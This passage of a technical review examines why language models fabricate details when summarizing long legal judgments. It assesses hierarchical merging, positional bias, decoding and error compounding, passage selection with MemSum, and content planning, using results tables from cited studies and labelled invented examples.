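A system can have the model merge the partial summaries into a new one instead of joining them end to end. This method, *hierarchical merging*, lets the model remove repetition and connect events described far apart in the judgment. Arjun and Madasamy used it in the 2025 competition on Indian judgments, as did Sheik, Puthayathu and colleagues (2025) in *Hierarchical Long-Document Summarization using LED for Legal Judgments*. Sheik and colleagues report more reliable summaries of long texts, but the competition scored entries by word overlap with expert summaries, so their result does not show whether merging added errors.

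Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, measured faithfulness. Their legal test set has 151 case files from Multi-LexSum, which average 156,447 tokens and have at least 100,000 each. Llama 3.1 summarized each file in chunks of 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly merged neighbouring summaries, in groups of up to 8,000 tokens, until one summary was left.

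An average file has about 20 chunks. If each chunk's summary is as long as the experts' summaries (1,147 tokens on average), six fit into a group, so Llama combines the 20 summaries into four, and then the four into one. It therefore writes out a fact from the first chunk three times, the last two times from its own summaries. At those later steps it can't correct a wrong date because it no longer has the original document, and each step can add new mistakes. If every step introduced errors into 3% of the facts it kept, almost 9% of the facts in the final summary would be wrong (1 − 0.97³).

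Ou and Lapata tried to prevent this by giving Llama passages from the file at each merging step. An extractive summarizer chose the passages, or a search program found them using the partial summary as its query. The passages either accompanied the partial summaries or replaced them. In another variant, Llama cited a passage after each sentence it wrote.

The table gives most of the results for case files. The last two columns show PRISMA scores. PRISMA uses GPT-4o mini to break the generated summary and the expert's summary into single facts, then calculates an F1 score from the matches.

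| Method | AlignScore, Llama 8B | AlignScore, Llama 70B | PRISMA, Llama 8B | PRISMA, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over a truncated file | 79.3 | 77.6 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Plain merging | 72.9 | 76.3 | 45.5 | 48.2 |
| Merging with citations | 82.0 | 82.7 | 43.0 | 47.3 |
| Extracted sentences added | 79.4 | 79.0 | 47.5 | 49.7 |
| Search results added | 79.4 | 78.8 | 46.1 | 49.8 |
| Extracted sentences instead of summaries | 79.4 | 79.9 | 41.9 | 42.7 |
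| Search results instead of summaries | 84.6 | 80.3 | 41.8 | 43.8 |

With the smaller Llama, plain merging scored 6.4 points lower on AlignScore than a single truncated pass, but with the larger Llama the gap was only 1.3 points. SummaC scores hardly changed with either model. The evidence that merging amplifies errors in legal files is therefore weak and comes mainly from the smaller model.

Merged summaries matched more of the experts' facts than truncated ones did, presumably because the average file was too long for Llama's 128,000-token window. Yet the truncated summaries' AlignScores were no worse. That would make sense for a prompted model, which can leave out the ending instead of making one up because it has not been trained to describe pages missing from its input.

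Adding source passages alongside the summaries improved both measures for both models. AlignScore rose by 6.5 points for the smaller Llama and about 2.5 for the larger. Replacing the summaries with passages also raised AlignScore but lowered the match with the experts' facts. Copying can inflate AlignScore, as the tests on human rights judgments showed, so the high score for search results in the bottom row is not good evidence of greater faithfulness. Citations greatly raised AlignScore but slightly reduced the match with the experts' facts.

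Ou and Lapata manually checked summaries of only one novel. They broke summaries by the larger Llama into claims and found that 59% were correct with plain merging and 73% when extracted sentences were added. Only 49% were correct when extracted sentences replaced the summaries being merged, although on novels replacing them gave a higher average AlignScore than adding to them. The percentages suggest that each summary had a few dozen claims at most, and one novel is weak evidence about case files. Still, the result is a reason to keep the summaries being merged and use the extracted sentences as supporting evidence.

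### Position in the source

Even when a whole document fits in the context window, the model may summarize some parts more faithfully than others. The main evidence comes from outside law. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) had several models summarize news and scientific papers, usually in sets of five documents or sections. For each summary sentence, they used MiniCheck to find the document that supported it best, then averaged the support scores by position. On four of the six collections, sentences about the first and last documents generally scored higher than sentences about the middle ones.

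In a second experiment, they moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end before GPT-4o wrote its summary. These are the average faithfulness scores:

| Collection | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| MultiNews | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| ArXiv | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| SummHay | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

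The middle was clearly the worst position only in MultiXScience, and on ArXiv and PubMed it was marginally the best. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy against human labels was about 63% in the researchers' own tests, so differences of a point or two mean little. The largest effect was on SummHay, where each source has 100 documents and about 88,000 words. GPT-4o did far better there when the important documents came last. Wan and colleagues suggest that models shift their focus towards the end as the input grows. When the researchers added documents one at a time, faithfulness on the scientific papers fell at first and then recovered.

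None of these collections contains court judgments, although the ArXiv sources, at about 5,800 words, are close in length to the Indian judgments. If the pattern carries over, the ruling at the end of a judgment is fairly safe from distortion and the reasoning in the middle is at greater risk. GPT-4 Turbo's summary of the flag case, which gave the right result but the wrong reason, would fit this pattern, but one example can't show that position caused the error. A lawyer could test this by tracing each false statement in a set of summaries to the paragraph it distorts.

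Simple remedies had mixed results. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the middle documents made its summaries more faithful to them on two collections. On PubMed, telling it to focus on the *top* documents worked better for the middle ones. Merging partial summaries, or updating one summary as each new document arrived, produced less faithful summaries than a plain prompt on every collection tested. When updating, the model tended to either keep its existing summary or concentrate on the newest document.

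Position can also affect how well a model checks summaries. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy in evaluating chemistry summaries fell from 63.4% to 57.4% when Wan and colleagues moved the most relevant sections to the middle. A model that checks a summary against a whole judgment may miss errors in the same places where the summarizer makes them.

### What million-token windows changed

A context window of a million tokens holds any judgment in these collections and nearly all of the case files. Truncating or chunking a single judgment is now a choice developers make to save money or use a small model, so the errors it causes are avoidable.

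Dou and colleagues concluded from their tests of 2025 models that the remaining problem on whole case files is mostly omission. Even the models with million-token windows scored lower on the longest files than on the shortest. The tests did not count invented statements, so they cannot show that long windows have eliminated such statements.

An omission can also lead to a false statement. Suppose a case file contains an order blocking a prison policy and, 200,000 tokens later, an appeal court's decision to reverse it. A summary that omits the reversal and reports that "the district court blocked the policy" is incomplete but faithful. If it also states that the policy "remains blocked", it contradicts the file.

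## Why writing in a single pass can produce fabrication

A model that has read the whole judgment still writes its summary one token at a time, and it normally can't change what it has written. If it starts a sentence that needs a date, it tends to supply one, even when it hasn't found the right date in the judgment.

### How a sentence can force a guess

The probability of a whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

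*P*(*y* | *x*) = Π*ₜ* *P*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the source and *yₜ* is token *t* of the summary. Each probability depends on the source and on everything the model has written so far, including its mistakes.

In an invented judgment, a man suffers an injury on 3 April 2018 and sues in the High Court on 4 March 2020. The court holds a hearing on 12 May 2020. The law gives him two years to sue, so he is in time by a month. The model has written "The suit was filed" and gives three continuations these probabilities, with each phrase treated as one step:

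| Continuation | First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on", then "12 May 2020" (the hearing) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| "on", then "4 March 2020" (correct) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| "in the High Court", then a full stop | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

*Greedy decoding* always chooses the most probable next step. Here it first chooses "on", which only a date can follow, and then the most probable date, which is wrong. The sentence without a date is true and has the highest probability overall, when the probabilities of its steps are multiplied, but greedy decoding ruled it out by choosing "on" at the first step.

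The model may then build on the false date by writing "more than two years after the accident", which is correct arithmetic from the wrong date, and concluding that the claim was out of time. A check for numbers that don't appear in the judgment would miss the original error because 12 May 2020 does appear there.

*Beam search* keeps several partial sentences and compares their products, so it could find the sentence without a date. It doesn't help when the model gives false sentences the highest probabilities. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022) gives an example from BART. The tennis player Venus Williams was involved in a car accident that killed a 78-year-old man, but all five summaries of the news story produced by ordinary beam search stated that Williams had died.

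### Whether one error leads to another

Longer summaries contain more errors even if no error causes another. If each sentence has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, a 40-sentence summary has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Errors *compound* only when one makes the next more likely, as the false filing date did.

The best evidence that errors compound comes from models answering from memory. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had open models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

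An obscure topic could also produce a run of errors, so Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. In another experiment, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the token probabilities only between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the errors in the next claim, which suggests that the first error helps cause the second.

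The larger model was still more accurate. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. After an unsupported claim, the rates were roughly 80% and 50%, calculated from the ratios above.

Chakrabarti did not study summarization, where the model can consult the source again for every sentence. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries of short, non-legal documents. They found no clear sign that an unfaithful sentence made any of the next four sentences more likely to be unfaithful. However, the summaries averaged only five sentences, and about 15% of sentences were unfaithful, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. In a 35-sentence summary of a judgment, an early error could affect many more later sentences.

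### Errors near the end of the summary

If errors compound, later sentences should be less faithful than earlier ones. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, looked for this pattern in summaries by four models, mainly of Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Each model wrote short summaries, with a target of 100 to 200 words, and long ones, with a target of about 30% of the article's length. The long summaries often fell short of their target. For 7,000-token articles, the target was 1,400 to 1,750 words, but the models' averages ranged from 751 to 925.

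The researchers used Llama to split each summary sentence into single facts. As in SummaC-ZS, they scored each fact by the entailment probability of its best-matching source sentence. They then divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part.

The table averages their results over the eight article lengths. The last two columns show how many hundredths the final fifth fell below the average of the first four. The figures come from the paper's appendix because its main text mislabels GPT-4o mini's scores for long summaries as Llama's.

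| Model | First fifth (long) | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Drop, long summaries | Drop, short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

Three of the four models were clearly less faithful at the end of long summaries. Llama showed a similar drop on scientific papers (6.0 on arXiv and 8.2 on PubMed) and on US government reports (5.4). The study included no legal judgments. Headnotes usually give the facts before the holding, so if the pattern carries over to law, they are more likely to misstate the holding than the facts.

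Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse as summaries get longer. In their graphs, scores fall below 0.6 by about the 45th sentence in summaries of the longest articles. But for both GPT-4o mini and Mistral, the drop in the final fifth was larger in short summaries than in long ones. GPT-4o mini's short summaries of 7,000-token articles averaged 172 words, so the final fifth was only a sentence or two, which leaves little room for errors to compound. Scores for Llama's long summaries also stayed fairly level until the last fifth, whereas compounding should have produced a steadier decline.

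Another explanation is that models often end with a generalization, such as "Her work had a lasting influence on the field", whose evidence is spread across the article. As with SummaC, such a statement can score low even when it is true.

The researchers tested whether summaries naturally become less faithful towards the end. Faithfulness scores for human-written summaries of news stories dipped in the middle and then recovered, while scores for Llama's summaries of the same kind of story fell below 0.6. But the human summaries came from CNN/DailyMail and were lists of highlights, which seldom end with a generalization, so the comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

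### Attention, and the remedies tried

Yang and colleagues propose that the cause is *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. As the summary grows, the model may draw more on its own text and less on the source. In Llama, the average attention weight for the final sentence was nearly four times that for the first and middle sentences. In Mistral, the weights were similar for all three.

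This is weak evidence of a cause. It compares two models, and Mistral's short summaries also became less faithful at the end. The final sentence of any summary follows more of the model's own text than earlier sentences do.

Models may also make more errors when they run out of obvious things to write. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) tested this with models that describe images. Errors came earlier when the researchers cropped the image to about a third of its area, and when the prompt already contained two sentences of description and asked for other details. Length alone can't explain either result. A prompt that demands a 1,000-word summary of a simple judgment might cause the same problem.

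Yang and colleagues tried four remedies on 7,000-token Wikipedia articles:

| Method | Average of first four fifths | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Summarizing 2,048-token chunks, then merging (BooookScore) | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Skipping less important attention links (MInference) | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| A Llama model trained to write long texts (LongWriter) | 0.77 | 0.70 |
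| Adjusting token probabilities to favour the source (AdaCAD) | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Merging chunk summaries almost removed the drop. AdaCAD raised the average score just as much but did not improve the last fifth. Small differences mean little here, because Llama's scores at the same article length differed by up to 0.04 between this experiment and the main one.

Merging may not work as well for legal documents, since plain merging did not improve AlignScore in Ou and Lapata's tests on US case files.

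### Why the model doesn't leave the date out

The model in the invented case could have written "The suit was filed" and stopped. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing both push models towards guessing.

The first part of their argument concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast one-off details like these with recurring patterns such as grammar. This contrast helps explain how a model can write a grammatical sentence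 that contains a wrong date.

Kalai and colleagues argue that openings like "was born on" are not the underlying cause. People also produce one word at a time, and a model that generated whole texts at once would face the same statistical problem. However, they deliberately leave computation out of their analysis. In the invented case, the model assigned a higher probability to the sentence without a date, and the error came from greedy decoding, a computational shortcut.

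The second part concerns scoring. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

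The argument about rare facts is weaker when the source is in the prompt, because the model can take a detail such as the filing date from the judgment instead of recalling it. It matters more when the judgment omits a detail or truncation removes it. But a model can still make mistakes about text in its prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one.

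The argument about scoring applies more directly. If the expert wrote "The suit was filed in August 2002", these are the ROUGE-L F1 scores for four possible sentences:

| Model's sentence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| The suit was filed in August 2002 | 100% |
| The suit was filed in June 2002 | 86% |
| The suit was filed | 73% |
| The suit was filed in June 2003 | 71% |

Under ROUGE-L, a summary that gives a date with the wrong month scores higher than one that omits the date, and a completely wrong date barely lowers the score. Santosh and colleagues used ROUGE-L to choose which version of their summarizer to keep during training, so this scoring can affect which model people use. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. A summarizer can abstain by leaving out an uncertain detail.

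### The argument against end-to-end models

Santosh and colleagues attribute fabrication partly to how much an end-to-end model has to do at once. To write one sentence about a filing date, the model must select the filing as important, place it in the right order, word the sentence and get the date right. Nobody can inspect the model's choice of content separately from its wording.

One example is a sexual harassment lawsuit against a furniture company. The suit began in August 2002 and ended with a consent decree (a settlement that a court enforces) in October 2003. A model without a content plan left out the filing and attached its date to the settlement, writing that the parties settled in August 2002. If the model had first listed the events and dates, an editor could have checked whether the mistake was already in the list.

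The argument is a hypothesis about why such errors happen, and the same errors have other possible causes. Each explanation predicts that a different change would help:

| Explanation | Change that should reduce unsupported statements |
|---|---|
| Too many tasks at once | Separating the tasks, with the same model, source text and training data |
| A short context window | A longer window, still with a single pass |
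| Weak training data | Reference summaries without unsupported content |
| A small model | A more capable model, still with a single pass |

More than one of these explanations fits the furniture case. If truncation removed the end of the file, the settlement date may never have been in the model's input. A weak model could also have had both dates in its input and confused them. Learned patterns explain other errors, such as American courts appearing in summaries of Indian cases.

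A fair test of whether writing in a single pass produces fabrication has to change only the number of stages. This is difficult because selecting content first also shortens the text that the final model reads. Santosh and colleagues' experiment with staged models has this problem.

Model quality affects faithfulness. In the study by Ding and colleagues, 32% of Qwen3 8B's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 6% of GPT-5's and 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no separate reasoning stage, so a single pass can produce very few errors, at least on short documents. Many newer models reason before they answer and could select and order the content then, so the line between end-to-end and staged writing is less clear for them.

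Separate stages can also make errors harder to catch. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examined systems in which several language models pass work along a chain. A false statement that was checkable at first could become part of an approved conclusion by the fourth stage, and GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points along the chain. Running the same checks between stages, instead of only at the end, reduced the share of hallucinations that survived by 42.2 points but also lowered the output's internal consistency score from 4.44 to 3.93.

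## Selecting passages before writing the summary

The simplest way to divide the work of summarizing is to choose the passages first. An *extract-then-write* system scores every sentence in the judgment and gives only the highest-scoring ones to the model that writes the summary. A judgment of 300 sentences might shrink to 30. This is more drastic than filling in a checklist chunk by chunk, as Dou and colleagues did, or splitting the judgment into its parts, because the writing model never receives the other 270 sentences.

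Selecting passages first could reduce fabrication by giving the writing model relevant text from anywhere in the source. If a settlement appears 90,000 tokens into a case file, a selector can still pass its terms to a model that reads only 1,024 tokens. Models with million-token windows can read that far without a selector, but they might still do better with less irrelevant text. For example, if the selector keeps the sentence with the filing date and drops the one with the hearing date, the writing model can't confuse the two.

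Selecting passages first may also improve training. Sentences chosen for their similarity to the expert's summary support more of it than the judgment's opening pages do, so the model is trained on fewer statements that its input doesn't support.

### How MemSum picks sentences

Gu, Ash and Hahnloser (2021), in *MemSum*, describe a selector that Santosh and colleagues and Ou and Lapata later used on legal texts. It picks one sentence at a time. Before each pick, it represents every remaining sentence in three ways:

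1. The *local* representation encodes the words of the sentence itself.
2. The *context* representation encodes its position in the document and the sentences around it.
3. The *history* representation relates it to the sentences already in the extract and to those still available.

A small network turns these into a score for each sentence and a probability that the extract is complete. If that probability reaches a threshold (0.6 for government reports), MemSum stops. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring sentence, updates the history and rescores the remaining sentences. It also stops if the extract reaches a fixed maximum number of sentences.

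MemSum's history of the sentences it has already selected prevents repetition. Gu and colleagues tested this on a version of a medical dataset in which every sentence appeared twice. Without the history, 41% of the sentences in MemSum's extracts were duplicates, and with it there were none. The history should help with judgments, where a judge may state the same conclusion several times.

In training, MemSum learns from sets of sentences that already overlap heavily with the reference summary. It makes the picks in each set more probable, in proportion to this reward:

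reward = (ROUGE-1 + ROUGE-2 + ROUGE-L) ÷ 3 × 1/(*T* + 1)

Here *T* is the number of sentences in the extract, so the last factor favours short extracts. ROUGE-1 counts single words shared with the expert's summary, so the reward measures word overlap, not faithfulness.

Selecting passages by the wording they share with an expert's summary can miss the court's decision. Suppose a judge writes, "The tenant says that the notice was invalid because it gave only 20 days. I cannot accept that submission." The expert writes, "The court rejected the argument that the notice was invalid because it gave only 20 days." The judge's first sentence shares ten pairs of adjacent words with the expert's, but the second, which rejects the argument, shares none.

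| Extract | ROUGE-2 F1 | After the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's argument | 71% | 0.36 |
| The argument and the court's rejection of it | 63% | 0.21 |

With ROUGE-2 alone as the reward, MemSum scores higher if it keeps the tenant's argument and drops the rejection. One sentence affects the score much less in a full-length extract, but in the same direction. The model that writes the summary could still attribute the argument correctly because the sentence begins "The tenant says". But judges often spend a paragraph on an argument and name the party only at the start.

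### When copied sentences mislead

In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) measured how often copied sentences mislead. Annotators checked 1,600 extracts, produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles, and found at least one of five types of problem in 30.3% of them. The legal examples in the table are invented.

| Problem | Share of extracts | What it might look like in a judgment |
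|---|---|---|
| A pronoun or phrase refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | "He forged the deed" comes after a sentence about the claimant, but the judge meant a witness |
| A pronoun or phrase has no clear referent | 15.4% | "That test is not met", with no test mentioned |
| A linking word joins unrelated statements | 1.1% | "The appeal therefore succeeds" comes after a ground that the judge rejected |
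| A linking word has lost the statement it depends on | 10.7% | "However, the notice was late", without the general rule it qualifies |
| The choice of sentences misleads in some other way | 4.9% | The extract contains only the facts that favour one party |

Only the wrong references and false links make an extract say something the source does not support, and together they affected at most about 5% of extracts. The missing referents and broken links mostly confuse readers, but in an extract-then-write system they can also lead to false statements. A person who reads "That test is not met" can see that the extract doesn't identify the test, whereas a model that has to write a complete sentence may supply the wrong one.

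Two systems that used the reference summary to choose the text with the highest ROUGE score had the most problems, while taking the first three sentences caused the fewest. MemSum may have similar problems because its reward is also based on ROUGE. Sentences taken from scattered places are more likely to lose their context than adjacent sentences. The percentages are for news and may not carry over to judgments.

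Bauer, Stammbach and colleagues (2023), in *Legal Extractive Summarization of U.S. Court Opinions*, trained MemSum on 410,732 opinions in which people had marked the key passages. A US lawyer compared its extracts with the human ones for 14 prominent Supreme Court cases, without knowing which was which. The lawyer slightly preferred the human version in ten cases and MemSum's in two, with two ties. MemSum did about as well as the human extracts on the facts but worse on the law and policy.

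Some of the extracts would still be poor material for a writing model. The one from *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) begins with "Under that doctrine", without naming the doctrine. It includes the court's question whether segregated schools deny minority children equal opportunities, but not the answer, which was yes. A current model could probably supply the answer for *Brown*, but with an obscure case it would have to leave the answer out or guess. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the three sentences MemSum picked first concern whether a lawsuit about a pregnancy can continue after the pregnancy ends, not the right to abortion.

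Bauer and colleagues meant these extracts to be read as summaries, but a selector that passes text to a writing model can keep more of it. It can also correct some of the pronouns and phrases that refer to the wrong thing in an extract. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program to find these and replace them with the correct name. It found 28 of the 60 that annotators had marked and fixed 16 of those 28.

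### An early test on civil rights cases

*Faithfulness and Content Selection in Long-Input Multi-Document Summarisation* (Sebire, 2023) tested passage selection on the case files in Multi-LexSum, using the short summaries. The files averaged about 99,000 words, but PEGASUS, the model used to write summaries, could read only 1,024 tokens. PEGASUS is now very old, so the results matter mainly for what they show about the method.

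Sebire first used the expert summaries to label the sentences in each file that best matched them, then trained a second model, CaseLawBERT, to predict those labels from the sentence alone. For a new case, CaseLawBERT ranked every sentence in the file, and PEGASUS received the top ones in chronological order. In the "windows" version, PEGASUS also received the sentences before and after each chosen one. For comparison, Sebire reproduced an earlier method that takes the first few tokens of every document.

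The table also includes results from letting the selector use the expert's summary to choose passages. This is impossible in practice, but it indicates how much a better selector could achieve. Entailment is the average probability, estimated by another model, that PEGASUS's input supports each summary sentence.

| Input to PEGASUS | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of each document | 43.2 | 19.3 | 0.29 |
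| Predicted sentences | 43.6 | 19.3 | 0.51 |
| Predicted sentences, with neighbours | 44.2 | 19.3 | 0.56 |
| Sentences chosen using the expert's summary | 51.0 | 26.5 | 0.49 |
| The same, with neighbours | 48.0 | 23.3 | 0.55 |

Sebire attributes the rise from 0.29 to above 0.5, which looks like a large gain in faithfulness, largely to selection, but the new systems also differed from the old one in other ways. Sebire had cleaned the documents, put them in date order, and removed training cases whose source lacked too many of the names and other details in the expert's summary. Removing those cases could reduce fabrication by itself. Sebire also tested the start of each document after the same cleaning, but reported only its similarity to the expert summaries, not its entailment score.

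The entailment scores also compare each summary with the selected text rather than the whole file. If the selector keeps an argument but drops the court's rejection of it, a summary that presents the argument as the ruling could score well. Copying also raises the scores, and Sebire noticed that the summaries reproduced long fragments of their input, including stray numerals. The experts' summaries scored only about 0.36 against the predicted sentences.

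Entailment was higher when the predicted input included neighbouring sentences, even though its average length was about the same (966 tokens with them and 1,001 without). Fewer passages with more context therefore seem to be a better use of the space. Using whole paragraphs, however, lowered the ROUGE scores.

Sebire also read the summaries of ten cases. Those written from selected sentences generally contained less invented material than those from the earlier method, which often named the wrong law as the one allegedly broken. It was still common for real dates and sums to appear in the wrong context, and for facts from precedents to appear as facts of the case itself. The error with precedents occurred even when the selector used the expert's summary, so a better predictor of word overlap would not fix it. It probably occurs because discussions of precedents are full of the same legal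 vocabulary.

In Ou and Lapata's more recent tests on case files, merging only the passages MemSum selected produced summaries that matched the experts' facts less closely than merging partial summaries did. One reason is that copied passages tend to describe a single event at length, while a summary of the same size covers several. In the one novel they checked by hand, the share of claims that were absent from the book rose from 14% to 28%. They suggest that combining passages from different places can confuse the model.

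### A three-stage prompt

Current language models can select and write without any special training. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2026), in *A Tree-of-Thoughts Inspired Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Judgement Summarization using LLMs*, tested this in June 2026 with three prompts in a row:

1. The model copies the most important sentences on the facts, the issues, the holding and the court's reasoning.
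2. It rates each group from 1 to 5 for completeness and for whether the sentences are exact copies.
3. It writes a summary in new sentences, using only the "validated" extracts.

The second stage is a weak check because the model rates its own work, and the printed prompt includes the extracts but not the judgment. Unless the judgment is still in the conversation, the model can't identify what is missing or check whether a sentence is an exact copy. The paper also doesn't describe what happens to a group with a low rating.

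Deroy and colleagues compared this method with single prompts that asked for either an extractive or an abstractive summary. They used 50 Indian judgments that legal experts had summarized.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1, ROUGE-2 | DeepSeek-R1, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.2, ROUGE-2 | Llama 3.2, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive prompt | 29.5 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Abstractive prompt | 24.9 | 26.2 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
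| Three stages | 30.6 | 28.5 | 23.9 | 25.9 |

The three-stage method did best on both measures, though with Llama it beat the abstractive prompt by less than one point. The study's other three measures also compare the summary with the expert's, so none of the results measure faithfulness. The results also don't isolate the effect of selecting passages, because the prompts ask for different content. The three-stage prompts tell the model to cover the facts, issues, holding and reasoning, while the abstractive prompt asks only for a readable summary that keeps the important details. Adding that list to the abstractive prompt might have produced the same gain.

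### Nine teams and 1,800 judgments

The 2025 JUST-NLP competition compared a wider range of methods. Datta and colleagues gave nine teams 1,200 Indian judgments with summaries for training and 200 for validation, then tested their systems on another 400. They ranked the teams by the average of ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BLEU. BLEU measures how many of the summary's short word sequences also appear in the expert's summary.

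| Rank | Team | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FourCorners | Small Qwen3 model, trained on long judgments and then rewarded for ROUGE and BLEU | 29.9 |
| 2 | Juris-Summ | LED, with longer judgments split and the summaries merged | 26.6 |
| 3 | TLDR-Uniandes | GPT-4.1 with a prompt that rewards copying | 24.6 |
| 4 | Contextors | Several models, with a program to choose the best summary | 22.5 |
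| 5 | GenAI-Lab | Retrieval of relevant passages, then writing | 21.3 |
| 6 | SCaLAR | Legal-Pegasus, with chunks based on sentence roles | 20.7 |
| 7 | BLANCKED | Selection of about 1,000 tokens, then Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2 |
| 8 | LegalAI | Selection of 20 sentences, then BART; also a version without selection | 18.8 |
| 9 | BDS-Lab | Legal-Pegasus, with chunks based on the judgment's parts | 14.7 |

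The teams that selected sentences and then wrote from them came seventh and eighth, but their ranks are weak evidence about the effect of selection. BLANCKED used Gemini without training it on the expert summaries, so its wording would naturally differ from the experts'. The winning team had trained its model to score higher on two of the measures used in the ranking.

The competition's ranking measured only shared wording, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that there was no factual check or review by legal experts. The ranking therefore can't support their suggestion that the retrieval systems' middling scores show better factual grounding.

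The third-placed team also compared methods using a single model, trying six approaches with GPT-4.1 on the 200 validation judgments (Chica, 2025, *Automatic Legal Judgment Summarization Using Large Language Models*). The averages below come from the three separate scores, because two of the averages printed in the paper don't match those scores.

| Approach | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Average |
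|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "Tl;Dr" prompt | 17.4 | 21.6 | 7.1 | 15.4 |
| Extract, then write | 22.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 20.5 |
| Prompt with three examples | 24.4 | 26.1 | 16.1 | 22.2 |
| Twenty stages, covering ten topics | 24.8 | 26.6 | 16.9 | 22.7 |
| Extract, then write, guided by the area of law | 26.0 | 26.9 | 17.8 | 23.6 |
| Single prompt that rewards copying | 27.1 | 27.2 | 20.0 | 24.8 |

Extract-then-write scored five points higher than the plain prompt but lower than a single prompt with no selection stage. The single prompt included an imaginary scoring system that rewarded copying long phrases, with the most points for sequences of 16 words or more. The extract-then-write version also included an instruction to build the summary from copied phrases, so the gains may come more from copying than from selection. The single prompt's scoring system also deducted 50 points for any name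 not in the judgment, but Chica did not test whether this reduced invented names.

### What selection does for single judgments

Santosh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on faithfulness. They chose MemSum over two other selectors because its extracts had the highest ROUGE scores. In one version of their system, LED summarized these extracts without a plan. On Canadian decisions, this version had an AlignScore of 64.4, compared with 63.1 when LED was given the full text, but its ROUGE-2 score was slightly lower. Most of these decisions already fit in LED's context window, so any real gain would have to come from removing distracting text. However, the 1.3-point rise could also come from closer copying. The paper describes AlignScore as comparing the summary with "the input context", which could mean the whole decision or only the extracts.

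For single judgments, selecting passages first has made summaries moderately more similar to expert ones in some comparisons, but none of these comparisons shows that it reduces fabrication. A convincing test would have one current model summarize each judgment twice, once from the whole text and once from selected passages, and have lawyers check both summaries against the full text. The lawyers would need to look especially for arguments reported as rulings, the error that selection seems most likely to add.

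## Planning the summary before writing it

A model can receive the right passages and still combine them wrongly, for example by attaching a filing date to a settlement. A *content plan* is an ordered outline that a model produces before it writes the summary. Because the model chooses the facts first, it should be less likely to begin a sentence that needs a date it hasn't found. An editor can also correct the plan before the model uses it.

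### Four kinds of plan

The table shows four possible plans for a summary of the invented injury case, in which the man sued in March 2020 and the court heard the case two months later.

| Kind of plan | Plan |
|---|---|
| Entity chain | 3 April 2018; High Court; 4 March 2020 |
| Questions and answers | When did the injury happen? 3 April 2018. When did the claimant sue? 4 March 2020. Was he in time? Yes. |
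| Argument structure | Issue; conclusion; reason |
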